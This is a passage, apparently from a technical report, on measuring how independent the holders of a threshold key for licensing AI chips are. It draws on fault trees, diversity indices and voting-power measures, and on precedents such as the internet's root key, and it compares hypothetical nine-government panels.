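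The designer can reduce this risk by adding doubtful coalitions to the list. But each addition makes it more likely that two of them will together include every holder, which leaves no possible rule. A designer who lists every suspected tie will probably find that the panel fails the Q2 condition.

Few governments would sign a treaty containing the list, because it would describe them as another country's likely accomplice. The drafters could write the rule in terms of regions or economic interests instead. Existing treaties already treat members differently. The UN Charter requires nine of fifteen votes for a substantive Security Council decision and gives five named states a veto. The council of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, divides its members into groups, and a majority in one group can block a decision that has the required two-thirds support overall.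 But categories chosen to avoid offence can fail to match actual loyalties. Regional groups, for example, would put India and Pakistan in the same bloc and Britain and Australia in different ones.

Alliances can also change during the life of the chips. The holders can adopt a new rule by resharing the key, which takes only a group that can sign under the old rule. Under "two of three blocs", any two blocs could do this without the third, either to correct an outdated list or to remove the third bloc from the panel.

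## Measures of effective independence

A designer choosing between two panels needs a way to score how well each would withstand causes that affect several holders at once. Nobody has published such a method for holders of cryptographic keys, so the measures below all come from other fields, such as nuclear safety, ecology and the study of voting. They can rank the same panels differently because they quantify different properties.

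Most measures of effective independence are easiest to follow with an example. A panel uses a 5-of-9 rule. Holders 1 to 4 belong to an alliance, and holders 4, 5 and 6 buy their HSMs from the same maker, so holder 4 has both ties. Holders 7, 8 and 9 have no known ties to anyone.

### The smallest number of causes

The simplest measure is the smallest number of causes that can put k holders under an attacker's control:

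R = the size of the smallest set of causes that together corrupt at least k holders

A cause here can be an order to the whole alliance, a flaw in the maker's HSMs or a bribe to one person. No single cause corrupts five holders on the example panel. But an order to the alliance corrupts four, and a bribe to any other holder adds a fifth, so R is 2.

The equivalent number for blocking, B, is the smallest number of causes that make at least n − k + 1 holders refuse. It is also 2 on this panel if the same causes can also lead holders to refuse. Under a 7-of-9 rule, R rises to 3, because an attacker needs the alliance, the maker and one of the last three holders. B falls to 1, because either the alliance or the maker's customers can withhold the three signatures needed to block.

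Safety engineers make this calculation with fault trees. A fault tree traces an unwanted event down to the basic failures that can cause it, through OR gates (any one failure is enough) and AND gates (all must happen). A minimal cut set is a group of basic failures that together cause the event, but would not if any one of them were removed. R is the size of the smallest such set. The example panel has 147 minimal cut sets. Six contain two causes, fifteen contain three, and the other 126 each consist of five holders corrupted individually.

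The closest thing to an existing independence audit applies this method to cloud computing. *A Flexible Architecture for Structural Reliability Auditing to the Clouds* (Zhai, 2015) describes a program that lists the network, hardware and software components each server needs, builds a fault tree and finds the minimal cut sets. On a small test cloud, the program found that the management software had put both copies of a storage service on the same physical server, so a single failure could take down a service that the owner thought would survive one.

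Finding every cut set in a large system can take a long time. On a model data centre with 4,176 devices, Zhai's complete search took over 17 hours, while a random search found 92% of the sets in an hour and a half. A key panel is much smaller. One with twenty common causes and nine individual bribes has 406 pairs and 3,654 triples. An ordinary computer can check them all in under a second, so the hard part is listing the causes.

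Blockchain researchers use a close relative, the Nakamoto coefficient, which Srinivasan and Lee, in *Quantifying Decentralization*, proposed in 2017. It sorts the parties by their share of control, s₁ being the largest, and counts how many it takes to reach a majority:

N = the smallest m for which s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ ≥ 0.51

Nine holders in blocs of five, two and two have a coefficient of 1, because one bloc holds more than 51% of the keys. Blocs of four, four and one have a coefficient of 2, because it takes two blocs to pass 51%. If the scheme's threshold changes, the 51% cutoff has to change too. *SoK* (2025), a review of such metrics, points out that the usual version does not measure the risk of attacks on systems that fail when a third of the participants are dishonest.

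The coefficient treats each party as separate, so its value depends on what counts as one party. *From Concept to Measurement* (2025) lists the possibilities for a blockchain, from single computers to the people who ultimately own them, and warns that shared ownership makes the coefficient overstate decentralisation. One person who runs blockchain computers, interviewed for *Decentralization* (2025), described "decentralisation theatre", in which a network has a high coefficient while 70% of its voting power runs on one hosting company's machines.

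Ndolo, Henningsen and Florian (2021), in *Crawling the MobileCoin Quorum System*, show how much the measure can depend on what is counted as one party. MobileCoin, a payment network, had ten validating computers, and any three could stop it by not responding. But one organisation ran three of the ten, seven were in the Netherlands, and Microsoft hosted nine. Counting by organisation, country or host therefore reduces the number needed to block the network from three to one. Microsoft could also have made the network split into two contradictory records.

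The number of holders needed to split a record has to be calculated separately. For a plain threshold, Florian, Henningsen and colleagues (2020), in *The Sum of Its Parts*, put the smallest group that can do it at 2k − n. That is five holders under a 7-of-9 rule but only one under a 5-of-9 rule, so a panel that signs licences by simple majority shouldn't use the same rule for its shared record.

R can mislead because it ignores how likely each cause is. A panel with blocs of three, three and three and a panel with blocs of four, four and one both have an R of 2. An attacker who already controls one of the largest blocs needs only one bribe to breach the second panel, but needs two bribes or another whole bloc to breach the first. If each bloc has a 2% chance of a common cause and each holder has a total risk of 5%, the chance of a breach is 0.19% for the first panel and 0.67% for the second.

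### The effective number from bloc sizes

A second measure looks at how evenly the seats are spread among blocs:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

where each s is one bloc's share of the seats. Competition regulators use the sum in the denominator to judge whether a few firms dominate a market, and political scientists use the whole formula to count the effective number of parties in a parliament. Three equal blocs score exactly 3. The only data it needs is a list of who belongs to which bloc.

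For blocs of five, two and two, the sum of squared shares is (25 + 4 + 4) / 81, so its reciprocal, N, is 81/33, or about 2.45. Blocs of four, four and one have the same N, because their sum is (16 + 16 + 1) / 81. But on a 5-of-9 panel, only the bloc of five can sign alone.

The next table keeps the 2% common cause for every bloc of two or more and the 5% total risk for each holder.

| Blocs | Effective number | R | Chance of a breach |
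|---|---|---|---|
| Nine separate holders | 9 | 5 | 0.0033% |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 4.8 | 3 | 0.05% |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.19% |
| 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.8 | 1 | 2.0% |
| 4, 4, 1 | 2.45 | 2 | 0.67% |
| 5, 2, 2 | 2.45 | 1 | 2.0% |

The effective number ranks one pair of panels in the wrong order. A panel with a bloc of five and four separate holders scores better than a panel with blocs of four, four and one, although it is three times as likely to be breached.

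Other versions of the formula don't fix this. Ecologists treat it as one member of a family called Hill numbers:

N = (s₁^q + s₂^q + …)^(1/(1 − q))

where a larger q gives more weight to large blocs, and q = 2 gives the version above. As q approaches 1, the formula becomes a measure based on entropy, which scores blocs of five, two and two at 2.7 and blocs of four, four and one at 2.6. The panel that one bloc can control then looks slightly more diverse. As q grows without limit, the score depends only on the largest bloc and comes out at 1.8 and 2.25, which is the right order. But it would still be 1.8 if the threshold rose to six and the bloc of five could no longer sign alone. No member of the family takes the threshold into account.

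The formula also needs blocs that don't overlap. On the example panel, holder 4 belongs both to the alliance and to the group of the maker's customers. The formula gives 3.5 if the designer puts holder 4 with the alliance, 3.9 if the designer puts holder 4 with the maker's other customers, and 2.1 if the designer merges all six linked holders into one bloc.

*Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) improves on raw entropy for organisations whose members vote with digital tokens. It groups voters with similar interests, then calculates the entropy of the groups instead of the individuals. Nobody can observe interests directly, so the paper estimates them from past votes. This is a sensible way to find blocs that the membership list doesn't show, but a new key panel has no past votes, and the entropy still doesn't account for the threshold.

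### The effective number from correlation

When ties are looser than blocs, the designer can start from the average correlation ρ between holders. If each holder has a chance p of corruption, the variance of the number corrupted is

n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the *proportion* corrupted. For m independent holders that variance is p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

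m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For nine holders with ρ = 0.2, m is 9/2.6, or about 3.5. Survey statisticians use the same formula when they interview several people from each household. Relatives tend to give similar answers, so nine such interviews provide less information than nine from separate homes.

The match with 3.5 independent holders is exact for the variance. It doesn't extend to the chance that five holders fall together. Here are two patterns of corruption for a nine-holder panel:

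| Holders corrupted | First pattern | Second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 72.3% |
| One | 16.2% | 23.4% |
| Four | 7.2% | 0% |
| Five | 0% | 4.3% |

If the compromised holders are chosen at random, each holder has a 5% risk under both patterns, and any two have a correlation of 0.2. Both patterns therefore give the panel an effective size of 3.5 independent holders. But under a 5-of-9 rule, the first pattern never leads to a breach, while the second does 4.3% of the time. The beta-binomial model from earlier in the report, with the same risk and correlation, gives a breach probability of 1.5%.

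These two patterns are the extremes that a result in finance allows. Babbs and Johnson (1999), in *Severe Loss Probabilities in Portfolio Credit Risk Models*, calculated the highest and lowest possible chances of many loans defaulting together, given only the default rate and the correlation. For 1,000 loans with a 5% default rate and a correlation of 7.66%, three widely used models put the chance of 500 or more defaults between 0.04% and 0.11%, but the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 1.8%. The models agreed fairly well because they made similar assumptions about the shape of the distribution, and the data could not test those assumptions.

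The credit-rating agency Moody's used to replace a pool of related debts with a smaller number of independent ones, much as m does. When pools came to consist largely of mortgage securities, it introduced a different method to account for the higher chance of many defaults at once.

A panel can also have a low average correlation and still contain a bloc. The earlier panel with one bloc of five has an average correlation of only about 0.11, so its m is 4.8. A panel with an even correlation of 0.2 has a worse m, 3.5, but its chance of a breach is 1.5%, compared with 2.0% for the panel with the bloc.

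m does suit questions about averages. If nine holders each estimated how much computing power a data centre was using, and their errors had a correlation of 0.2, their average would be about as accurate as that of three or four independent estimates.

### Similarity scores for partial ties

Two holders may share an alliance but not a supplier, while another two share only a laboratory that certified their equipment. In 2012 the mathematician Tom Leinster and the ecologist Christina Cobbold published a family of diversity measures that can handle ties of different strengths. They wanted to count species in a way that recognises that ten kinds of beetle are less varied than ten unrelated animals. Each pair gets a similarity z between 0 and 1, and for nine holders with equal weight the q = 2 version is

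D = 81 / (the sum of z over all ordered pairs, including each holder with itself)

Suppose experts give allies a similarity of 0.6 and customers of the same HSM maker 0.3. The nine holders paired with themselves contribute 9. The alliance has twelve ordered pairs, which contribute 7.2, and the maker's customers have six, which contribute 1.8. The sum is 18, so D is 4.5. Holder 4's overlapping ties cause no difficulty here because they only add more pairs.

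If every pair has the same similarity ρ, D becomes n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), the effective number from correlation. If similarities are all 0 or 1 and the blocs don't overlap, D becomes the effective number from bloc sizes. Both measures are therefore special cases of D, which, like them, does not account for the threshold. D also depends on q: for the example panel, it is 5.6 at q = 0 and approaches 2.6 as q grows without limit.

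The formula does not define similarity. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) suggests using shared genes or shared traits for species, and *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) applies the formula to places in AI-generated images. For key holders, one candidate is Jaccard similarity, which Zhai uses to compare cloud companies. It is the number of components two systems share divided by the number of distinct components across both. Among four database programs, the least similar pair scored 0.14 and the most similar 0.51.

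Jaccard similarity counts every component equally. Two holders who have nineteen different components each and one vulnerable security chip in common score 1/39, or under 0.03, even though an attacker could use one flaw to obtain both their shares. The designer would have to weight the components by how much damage each could do, and nobody has published suitable weights for key holders.

Similarities between pairs also can't show whether many ties have one source. Suppose five holders all have a similarity of 0.6 with one another. In one case they are under a joint command, and one order corrupts all five. In another, each pair has its own agreement, which can corrupt only those two holders. The table of similarities is the same in both cases, and so is D, at about 3.9 if the other four holders have no ties. But R is 1 under the joint command and 3 with the separate agreements.

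### Voting power within blocs

Voting theorists measure how much each member of a body matters to the outcome. The best-known measure is the Shapley value. If the nine holders sign in a random order, the holder whose signature completes the required five is pivotal, and a holder's power is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal. With a plain threshold and no blocs, each holder has a power of 1/9.

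The game theorist Guillermo Owen adapted the Shapley value in 1977 to players who belong to groups. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to power indices, describes his version as applying the value in two stages, first between the groups and then within them. This means counting only the orders in which each group's members sign one after another.

If five of nine holders must sign and they form blocs of four, four and one, the first bloc to sign is always too small and the second always supplies the fifth signature. Each bloc is second in a third of the possible orders, so each has a power of 1/3. Split equally within the blocs, this gives each member of the large blocs 1/12 and the single holder 1/3. An attacker who already controls one bloc would find the single holder the simplest to approach, so that holder needs the most protection. If the blocs instead have five, two and two members,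 each member of the large bloc has a power of 1/5 and the other four holders have none.

The calculation requires the access rule and the blocs, and it assumes that every order of blocs is equally likely. It therefore treats two rival alliances as being as willing to sign together as two friendly ones. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) instead counts only the smallest groups that can succeed, which is closer to how an attacker with limited resources would choose. Neither method accounts for how hard each holder is to corrupt.

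These indices divide a fixed total of 1 among the holders, so they cannot show whether the panel as a whole is safe. With nine separate holders, each gets 1/9 under a 9-of-9 rule, where an attacker has to corrupt all of them, and also under a 1-of-9 rule, where any one of them can sign alone.

### The chance of a breach under named scenarios

The remaining measure is the chance of a breach itself. The designer lists the combinations of common causes that might occur, estimates the probability of each, and adds up the results:

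P(breach) = Σ P(scenario) × P(at least k holders corrupted in that scenario)

For the example panel, suppose there is a 2% chance that an order corrupts the whole alliance and a 1% chance that a flaw corrupts all of the maker's customers. Each holder also has a separate 3% risk of corruption, and all these events are independent.

| Scenario | Probability | Chance of five or more corrupted | Contribution |
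|---|---|---|---|
| Order and flaw | 0.02% | 100% | 0.02% |
| Order only | 1.98% | 14% | 0.28% |
| Flaw only | 0.98% | 1.2% | 0.01% |
| Neither | 97.02% | 0.0003% | 0.0003% |

The total chance of a breach is 0.31%, and about nine tenths of it comes from the alliance acting without the flaw. The probability of the order therefore deserves more research than the probability of the flaw. Doubling the probability of the order nearly doubles the chance of a breach, while doubling the probability of the flaw raises it by less than a tenth.

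Within each scenario, the calculation uses the binomial formula for the remaining holders. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1981 *Fault Tree Handbook* allows this for backup components only if they work independently and have roughly the same chance of failure. Listing the common causes first is meant to satisfy that condition, but it fails to do so if the list is incomplete.

Suppose that holders 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9 all use one contractor to update their signing software, and the designer doesn't know it. If there is a 1% chance that someone corrupts all five through the contractor, the true chance of a breach is about 1.3%, four times the calculated 0.31%. R falls from 2 to 1. Most of the risk comes from the shared contractor, which the table omits.

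### Which figures to report

The designer ultimately wants to know the chance of a breach, and the counts R and B show what would have to go wrong for one to happen. A designer should report all three, because the probability and the counts fail in different ways.

The counts need no probabilities, so optimistic guesses can't improve them, but they don't distinguish a remote possibility from a likely one. The probability of a breach does, and it can separate the two panels with an R of 2 in the earlier table. However, it depends on guesses about people who may be trying to defeat the panel. It can also be almost the same for panels that differ in how easily an attacker could breach them. A panel on which a bloc of five has a 0.3% chance of receiving a corrupt order, and nothing else can go wrong, has almost the same chance of a breach as the example panel. The counts distinguish the two because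 an attacker who can issue that order needs nothing more on the first panel but would still be one holder short on the example panel.

Frank, Giridharan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* that distributed computing should replace counts with probabilities. They say that designing for up to f failed machines oversimplifies reality, and that systems could be cheaper and more reliable if they used each machine's own failure curve. Their case is strong for machines, which fail often enough to measure, but much weaker for governments holding a key, because no one has failure curves for them.

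Dropping the probability would also be a mistake. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave such a low chance of mission success that the agency turned from quantitative risk analysis to qualitative methods, which it relied on until after the *Challenger* accident in 1986. A panel's sponsors might likewise be tempted to publish only the figure that looks better.

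The other measures have narrower uses. Similarity scores can help sort a long list of candidates before anyone has mapped every cause, and the Owen value can show which holders need the most protection. The effective number from bloc sizes is quick to calculate but easy to misread. A designer who already knows the blocs can also find R quickly.

### Estimating correlation without a record

Ideally the designer would estimate the correlation ρ from past corruption of key holders. But there are very few known cases, and a successful corruption may stay secret.

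Even a long record without incidents would be weak evidence that holders are independent. The earlier panel with a correlation of 0.2 has no corrupted holders 77% of the time, and a panel of nine independent holders with a 3% risk each has none 76% of the time. A designer who saw several panels of one kind finish without an incident could not tell which kind they were, yet a breach is more than 5,000 times as likely on the correlated panels. Direct evidence would take far longer to collect, because showing with 95% confidence that the chance of a breach is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 panels without a breach.

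Experts therefore have to supply the numbers, and they should give ranges. The next table shows how much the results change with the value they choose, using the beta-binomial model for nine holders with a 5% risk each.

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of holders | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.0033% |
| 0.01 | 8.3 | 0.013% |
| 0.05 | 6.4 | 0.14% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.49% |
| 0.15 | 4.1 | 0.97% |
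| 0.2 | 3.5 | 1.5% |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 2.5% |

A correlation of 0.05 reduces the effective number of key holders only from 9 to 6.4, even though it raises the chance of a breach 40-fold. If an expert estimates that the correlation is between 0.05 and 0.3, the chance of a breach is between 0.14% and 2.5%. Nobody could reasonably claim a much more precise estimate of the correlation between two governments.

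When experts disagree about correlation, the designer should average the breach probabilities their estimates imply, not the correlations themselves. If one expert thinks the holders are independent and another, equally credible, puts ρ at 0.2, the average chance of a breach is about 0.75%. Using the average correlation of 0.1 would give 0.49%. The experts may also have relied on the same few intelligence reports, which would make their agreement weak evidence.

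Asking experts about events is probably better than asking them about ρ. Few people have useful intuitions about a correlation coefficient, and the two patterns of corruption described earlier show that even if ρ is known perfectly, the chance of a breach can be anywhere from zero to 4.3%. An expert on a region can say something useful about how likely an ally is to give in to a demand for its signature, or how many ministries use a particular contractor. Those answers can go directly into the scenario table.

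Ties that nobody has found all push the scores in one direction. Another common cause can lower R or leave it unchanged, but it can't raise it. It also lowers the effective numbers and, where corruption is rare, raises the chance of a breach. If every tie on the designer's list is real, each score is therefore an upper bound on the panel's independence. (A mistaken suspicion has the opposite effect and makes a panel look worse than it is.)

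A method ecologists use to count the fish in a lake might give a rough idea of how many ties are missing. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Similarly, two teams could search for ties separately. If one finds ten, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists, the estimate is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20 ties. The teams have found 14 between them, so about six remain. The method assumes that every tie is equally easy to find. Both teams would probably miss a secretly owned supplier such as Crypto AG, and the estimate would then be too low.

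### Candidates who hide their ties

Once a score decides who gets a seat, candidates have a reason to improve it without becoming more independent. Fábrega and colleagues describe how someone who owns 51% of a set of digital tokens can easily spread them over many addresses, so that every measure based on addresses shows widely dispersed ownership. A government could do something similar by sponsoring several formally separate agencies or by paying for a neutral country's equipment and staff.

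Audits that rely on candidates' own lists are particularly easy to cheat. Zhai warns that a cloud company could declare only some of its components to appear more independent than its competitors. If two holders have ten components each and share five, their Jaccard similarity is 5/15, or 0.33. If one of them leaves four of the shared components off its list, the figure drops to 1/15, or 0.07.

Some holders will have honest reasons for secrecy, since a list of a ministry's security equipment would help an attacker. Zhai's program lets companies encrypt their lists and still count the components they share, without revealing what those are. This would make governments more willing to take part. But it hides whether a shared component is a harmless cable or the chip that protects the key, and it doesn't stop a participant from submitting a false list.

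Zhai suggests two defences. Special hardware could confirm that each participant runs the audit properly, or participants could sign and keep the data they submit so that an authorised inspector can occasionally check it. For a panel of states, the inspector would need access to secure government buildings, which many states would refuse.

A scoring rule can at least remove the reward for leaving out information. If a candidate doesn't identify the maker of its security chip, the designer can assume it uses the same chip as most other holders. A blank then scores no better than the worst honest answer. A candidate could still lie, so the designer would still need purchase records, inspections or some other evidence that the candidate did not write.

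## Choosing a panel of AI chip key holders

Nobody has yet appointed holders for a key that controls AI chips, but several organisations already choose people or companies to share control of something valuable. Their rules show which ties between holders a selector can realistically check.

### The internet's root key

When a computer looks up a website's address, digital signatures can prove that nobody has altered the answer. The chain of signatures starts from one root key. ICANN, a non-profit in California, manages that key through its affiliate PTI, which runs the IANA service.

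IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets out who must cooperate to use the key. The key is stored in HSMs at two American sites, one on each coast. Each site has seven volunteers, called crypto officers, any three of whom can activate its HSMs. Another seven volunteers hold shares that protect the backups, and recovery requires five of them. All the volunteers must come from separate organisations with no affiliation to PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that runs the root's other signing key. The original rules also excluded people affiliated with the US Department of Commerce, according to IANA's *Launch TCR Selection* (2010).

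The rules for geography are looser. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* calls for diversity across the volunteers as a whole and sets no limit per country. In the current list, IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, three of the seven officers at each site live in NATO countries, the number needed to sign. Three of the seven recovery shares are in Five Eyes countries, enough to block a recovery. These people are engineers who live in those countries, not delegates of their governments, so the danger is smaller than these counts suggest. But a panel spread across many countries can still give one alliance enough seats to sign or to block a recovery.

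The host country matters more than where the officers live. The 14 officers live in 13 countries, but the policy requires everything needed to activate the HSMs to stay at the two sites. Each officer takes home only a physical key to an on-site safe-deposit box that holds the smartcards. The policy publishes the cards' PIN, 11223344. Anyone who seized a site and forced open enough boxes would therefore have both the HSM and the cards. The officers are valuable mainly as witnesses who would notice misuse.

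During the pandemic the officers could not travel, according to ICANN's slides for NOG.FI, a Finnish network operators' group. Some posted their box keys to IANA's staff and watched the ceremonies by video. This kept the root working, but the staff then had both the HSMs and the means to activate them. IANA's *KSK Emergency Rollover Plan* treats a lost or compromised key as a high-level incident and unavailable officers as a medium-level one. That ranking is reasonable for the root because officers sign months of material in advance. It would not be for Petrie's chips, because each licence has to match a fresh random number and so cannot be signed ahead of time.

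The rules for officers did not address dependence on one HSM maker. In April 2023 IANA learned that the maker of its Keyper HSMs was leaving the business. IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023) says the Keyper had been the only viable device with the highest certification, and it could not export a key to another maker's HSM. IANA therefore needed a new key as well as new hardware. ICANN tested HSMs from Thales and Utimaco and chose Thales, according to its *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024). With the new model, the officers' credentials are identical at both sites, so only the physical boxes tie each officer to one site.

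The root began signing with the new key on 11 October 2026, three and a half years after the maker's notice. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that the change went to plan, although ICANN was still assessing reports of some affected systems. Verisign had also used Keyper, and Wessels's *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* (2025) announced that Verisign was moving to Thales too. Both of the root's signing keys therefore went from one shared supplier to another.

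The root key's record is otherwise very good. IANA (2026) reports a sixteenth consecutive audit without exceptions. But such audits check whether the staff followed the controls, not whether the officers are independent of one another.

### Certificate logs and two public networks

Browsers use a simpler rule. A website proves its identity with a certificate, and public logs record certificates so that anyone can spot a false one. Each log returns a signed timestamp. Chrome requires timestamps from two logs for certificates that last up to 180 days and from three for longer ones, and at least two of the logs must have different operators. Apple achieves the same result by limiting how many timestamps from one operator count: one when two are required, and two when three are required. Both are bloc rules, because extra logs from one operator cannot replace a second operator.

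"Different" operators here are those with separate entries in a list that Google publishes. Under Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, new operators assert that they are organisationally independent of the existing ones and must tell Chrome if that changes. The rule does not limit how many operators can share a country or a cloud host.

Chrome used to require a timestamp from one of Google's own logs, which gave a single operator a veto. A commenter in the Let's Encrypt forum thread *Security Research* recalls that a 2018 outage of Google's logs stopped Let's Encrypt from issuing certificates. Chrome dropped the requirement in 2022.

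For a time, Chrome also guarded against failures caused by shared software. When a new type of log appeared in 2025, Chrome required at least one timestamp from the older type in case the untested programs running the new logs all failed together. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping this requirement once three operators were running the new type on two different programs, and Chrome's current policy no longer includes it.

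The Internet Computer, a blockchain network that runs other people's programs, sets numerical limits on more kinds of tie. It divides its machines, called nodes, into groups. Under the layout its token holders approved, an ordinary group has 13 nodes, with at most one from any provider, data centre or data-centre owner and at most two from any country. Larger groups that hold signing keys allow up to three per country. A group of 13 can tolerate four faulty nodes, so it can survive losing all its nodes in any two countries, but it might not survive three countries acting together. The nodes also share ties that these limits don't cover, since they all run the same core software on AMD processors.

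The League of Entropy produces public random numbers, which lotteries and blockchains use. Cloudflare, Protocol Labs, Kudelski Security, the Swiss university EPFL and the University of Chile founded it in 2019, and other organisations have joined since. More than half the members must sign to produce each number. If that many colluded, they could calculate future numbers without leaving a trace, much as a panel could secretly forge licences. To guard against this, the League relies on a mix of universities, companies and non-profits instead of numerical caps. Its members all run the same program, drand, which uses pairing-based cryptography.

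| System | Ties the rule limits | Ties it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Root key | Shared organisation, links to the root's managers | Alliance, host country, HSM maker |
| Certificate logs | Shared operator | Country, cloud host, software |
| Internet Computer | Provider, data centre and its owner, country | Alliance, software, processor maker |
| League of Entropy | Type of organisation, informally | Software, algorithm |

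None of the four limits alliances. That is reasonable for systems whose participants are mostly private, but a panel of states would have to.

### Three panels of nine

The next three panels apply these lessons to a 5-of-9 key. The governments are real, but their equipment, software and operators are invented. Each letter stands for the same HSM maker or program in all three panels. The first panel consists mostly of American allies.

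| Seat | Government | Alliance | HSM maker | Signing software | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | US allies | A | X | Own staff |
| 2 | United Kingdom | US allies | A | X | Own staff |
| 3 | Canada | US allies | A | X | Own staff |
| 4 | Australia | US allies | A | X | Own staff |
| 5 | Japan | US allies | A | X | Own staff |
| 6 | Netherlands | US allies | B | X | Own staff |
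| 7 | South Korea | US allies | B | X | Own staff |
| 8 | India | None | D | Own | Own staff |
| 9 | Brazil | None | E | Own | Own staff |

The second divides the seats between two rivals.

| Seat | Government | Alliance | HSM maker | Signing software | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | US allies | A | X | Own staff |
| 2 | United Kingdom | US allies | A | X | Own staff |
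| 3 | Japan | US allies | A | X | Own staff |
| 4 | Netherlands | US allies | A | X | Own staff |
| 5 | South Korea | US allies | A | X | Own staff |
| 6 | China | China's partners | C | Y | Own staff |
| 7 | Russia | China's partners | C | Y | Own staff |
| 8 | Belarus | China's partners | C | Y | Own staff |
| 9 | Pakistan | China's partners | C | Y | Own staff |

The third has three groups, and its unaligned members have hired one contractor to run their equipment.

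| Seat | Government | Alliance | HSM maker | Signing software | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | US allies | A | X | Own staff |
| 2 | United Kingdom | US allies | A | X | Own staff |
| 3 | Japan | US allies | A | X | Own staff |
| 4 | China | China's partners | C | Y | Own staff |
| 5 | Russia | China's partners | C | Y | Own staff |
| 6 | Pakistan | China's partners | C | Y | Own staff |
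| 7 | India | None | B | X | Contractor P |
| 8 | Brazil | None | B | X | Contractor P |
| 9 | Switzerland | None | B | Z | Contractor P |

Five holders on the third panel use program X, so a single flaw in that program would expose enough keys to sign anything, even though the panel looks the most balanced. If India and Brazil switch to program Z, which Switzerland uses, no single cause would affect more than three holders.

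After that change, each group has its own HSM maker and its own software. If an order corrupts all three American allies, a flaw in their HSMs adds nothing, because those seats are already corrupted. Spreading each maker's HSMs across the groups would look more diverse, but the same order plus a flaw in any maker's HSMs would corrupt five seats.

All the probabilities below are assumptions for the life of the key, and the causes are independent of one another.

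| Cause | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order or threat that corrupts a whole alliance | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| A flaw or intrusion that corrupts all users of one HSM maker, program or contractor | 0.2% | 1% | 2% |
| Separate corruption of one holder | 1% | 3% | 5% |

The results also assume that each cause is as likely to make holders refuse to sign as to make them sign something forbidden. R is again the smallest number of causes that can produce a forbidden signature, and B the smallest number that can block signing. The percentages use the middle assumptions, with the low and high results in brackets.

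| Panel and rule | R | B | Chance of misuse | Chance of a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied-led, 5 of 9 | 1 | 1 | 4.0% (0.9–8.8%) | 4.0% (0.9–8.8%) |
| Allied-led, any two of the allies, India and Brazil | 2 | 2 | 0.32% (0.03–1.1%) | 0.32% (0.03–1.1%) |
| Two rivals, 5 of 9 | 1 | 1 | 4.5% (0.9–11%) | 4.5% (0.9–11%) |
| Two rivals, three signatures from each side | 2 | 1 | 0.16% (0.01–0.8%) | 8.2% (1.8–18%) |
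| Three groups with program X on five seats, 5 of 9 | 1 | 1 | 1.4% (0.2–3.7%) | 1.4% (0.2–3.7%) |
| Three groups after the change, 5 of 9 | 2 | 2 | 0.51% (0.02–2.4%) | 0.51% (0.02–2.4%) |
| Three groups after the change, two members from each of two groups | 2 | 2 | 0.44% (0.02–2.0%) | 0.44% (0.02–2.0%) |

The ranges are wide, but under a 5-of-9 rule the corrected three-group panel has a lower risk than the other two at every level of the assumptions. Changing two holders' software cut its risk by almost two thirds. Switching to a bloc rule afterwards hardly reduced the risk further, because a plain threshold already works well for three equal groups.

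The allied-led panel gains far more from a bloc rule. If the seven allies share one vote, which requires four of them to agree, and India and Brazil have one vote each, the chance of misuse falls from 4.0% to 0.32%. The allies would probably reject this rule, because India and Brazil could sign licences without any of them. An attacker who bribed those two governments would also have the key.

No rule works well for two rivals, as the Q2 condition implies. The real chance of a block is higher than 8.2%, because that figure includes only corruption and technical failure. Rivals also often refuse each other's requests for ordinary political reasons.

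If contractor P in the three-group panel is an American company that must obey orders from Washington, one order could reach both it and the three allies. That would corrupt six seats, bring R back to 1 and make the chance of misuse at least 2%. The unaligned group may also be less separate than it looks, since India and Brazil belong to BRICS with China and Russia.

### When a weaker holder still helps

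One objection to diverse panels is that the additional holders may be easier to corrupt. A small country might have less experience guarding keys than the ally it replaces.

The earlier panel with a bloc of five, a 2% common cause and a 5% total risk per holder has a 2.0% chance of a breach. Suppose an independent outsider with a risk of r replaces one member of the bloc. If the common cause strikes, it now corrupts only four, and the attacker needs at least one of the other five. That happens with probability

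1 − 0.95⁴ × (1 − r)

Even if r is 50%, the chance of a breach falls to about 1.2%. The outsider helps until r reaches about 99%, because the fifth member of a bloc that can sign alone adds no protection against the common cause.

Outsiders need to be more reliable if they replace the whole bloc. Five independent outsiders with a 20% risk each would give a breach chance of 0.23%, still far below the 2.0% with the bloc, but the advantage disappears when each outsider's risk reaches about 36%. If the panel has no bloc, replacing a 5%-risk holder with a 20%-risk one raises the chance of a breach from 0.0033% to 0.0087%.

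These figures assume that the weaker holders are independent. Sharing a cheap contractor, for example, would violate this assumption. The panel should also pay for better security for its weakest members, because a determined attacker will start with them.

### Vetoes and emergencies

Adding groups can slow a panel down, but the delay depends on the approval rule. Suppose each holder independently has a 70% chance of answering an emergency request within an hour.

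| Rule | Chance of enough signatures within an hour |
|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 90% |
| Two members from each of two groups | 88% |
| 7 of 9 | 46% |
| Two members from each of three groups | 48% |

Requiring two of the three groups barely reduces speed, but requiring all three makes failure more likely than success. In a real emergency, the holders' answers would also be correlated, because a crisis that occupies one government may also occupy its allies.

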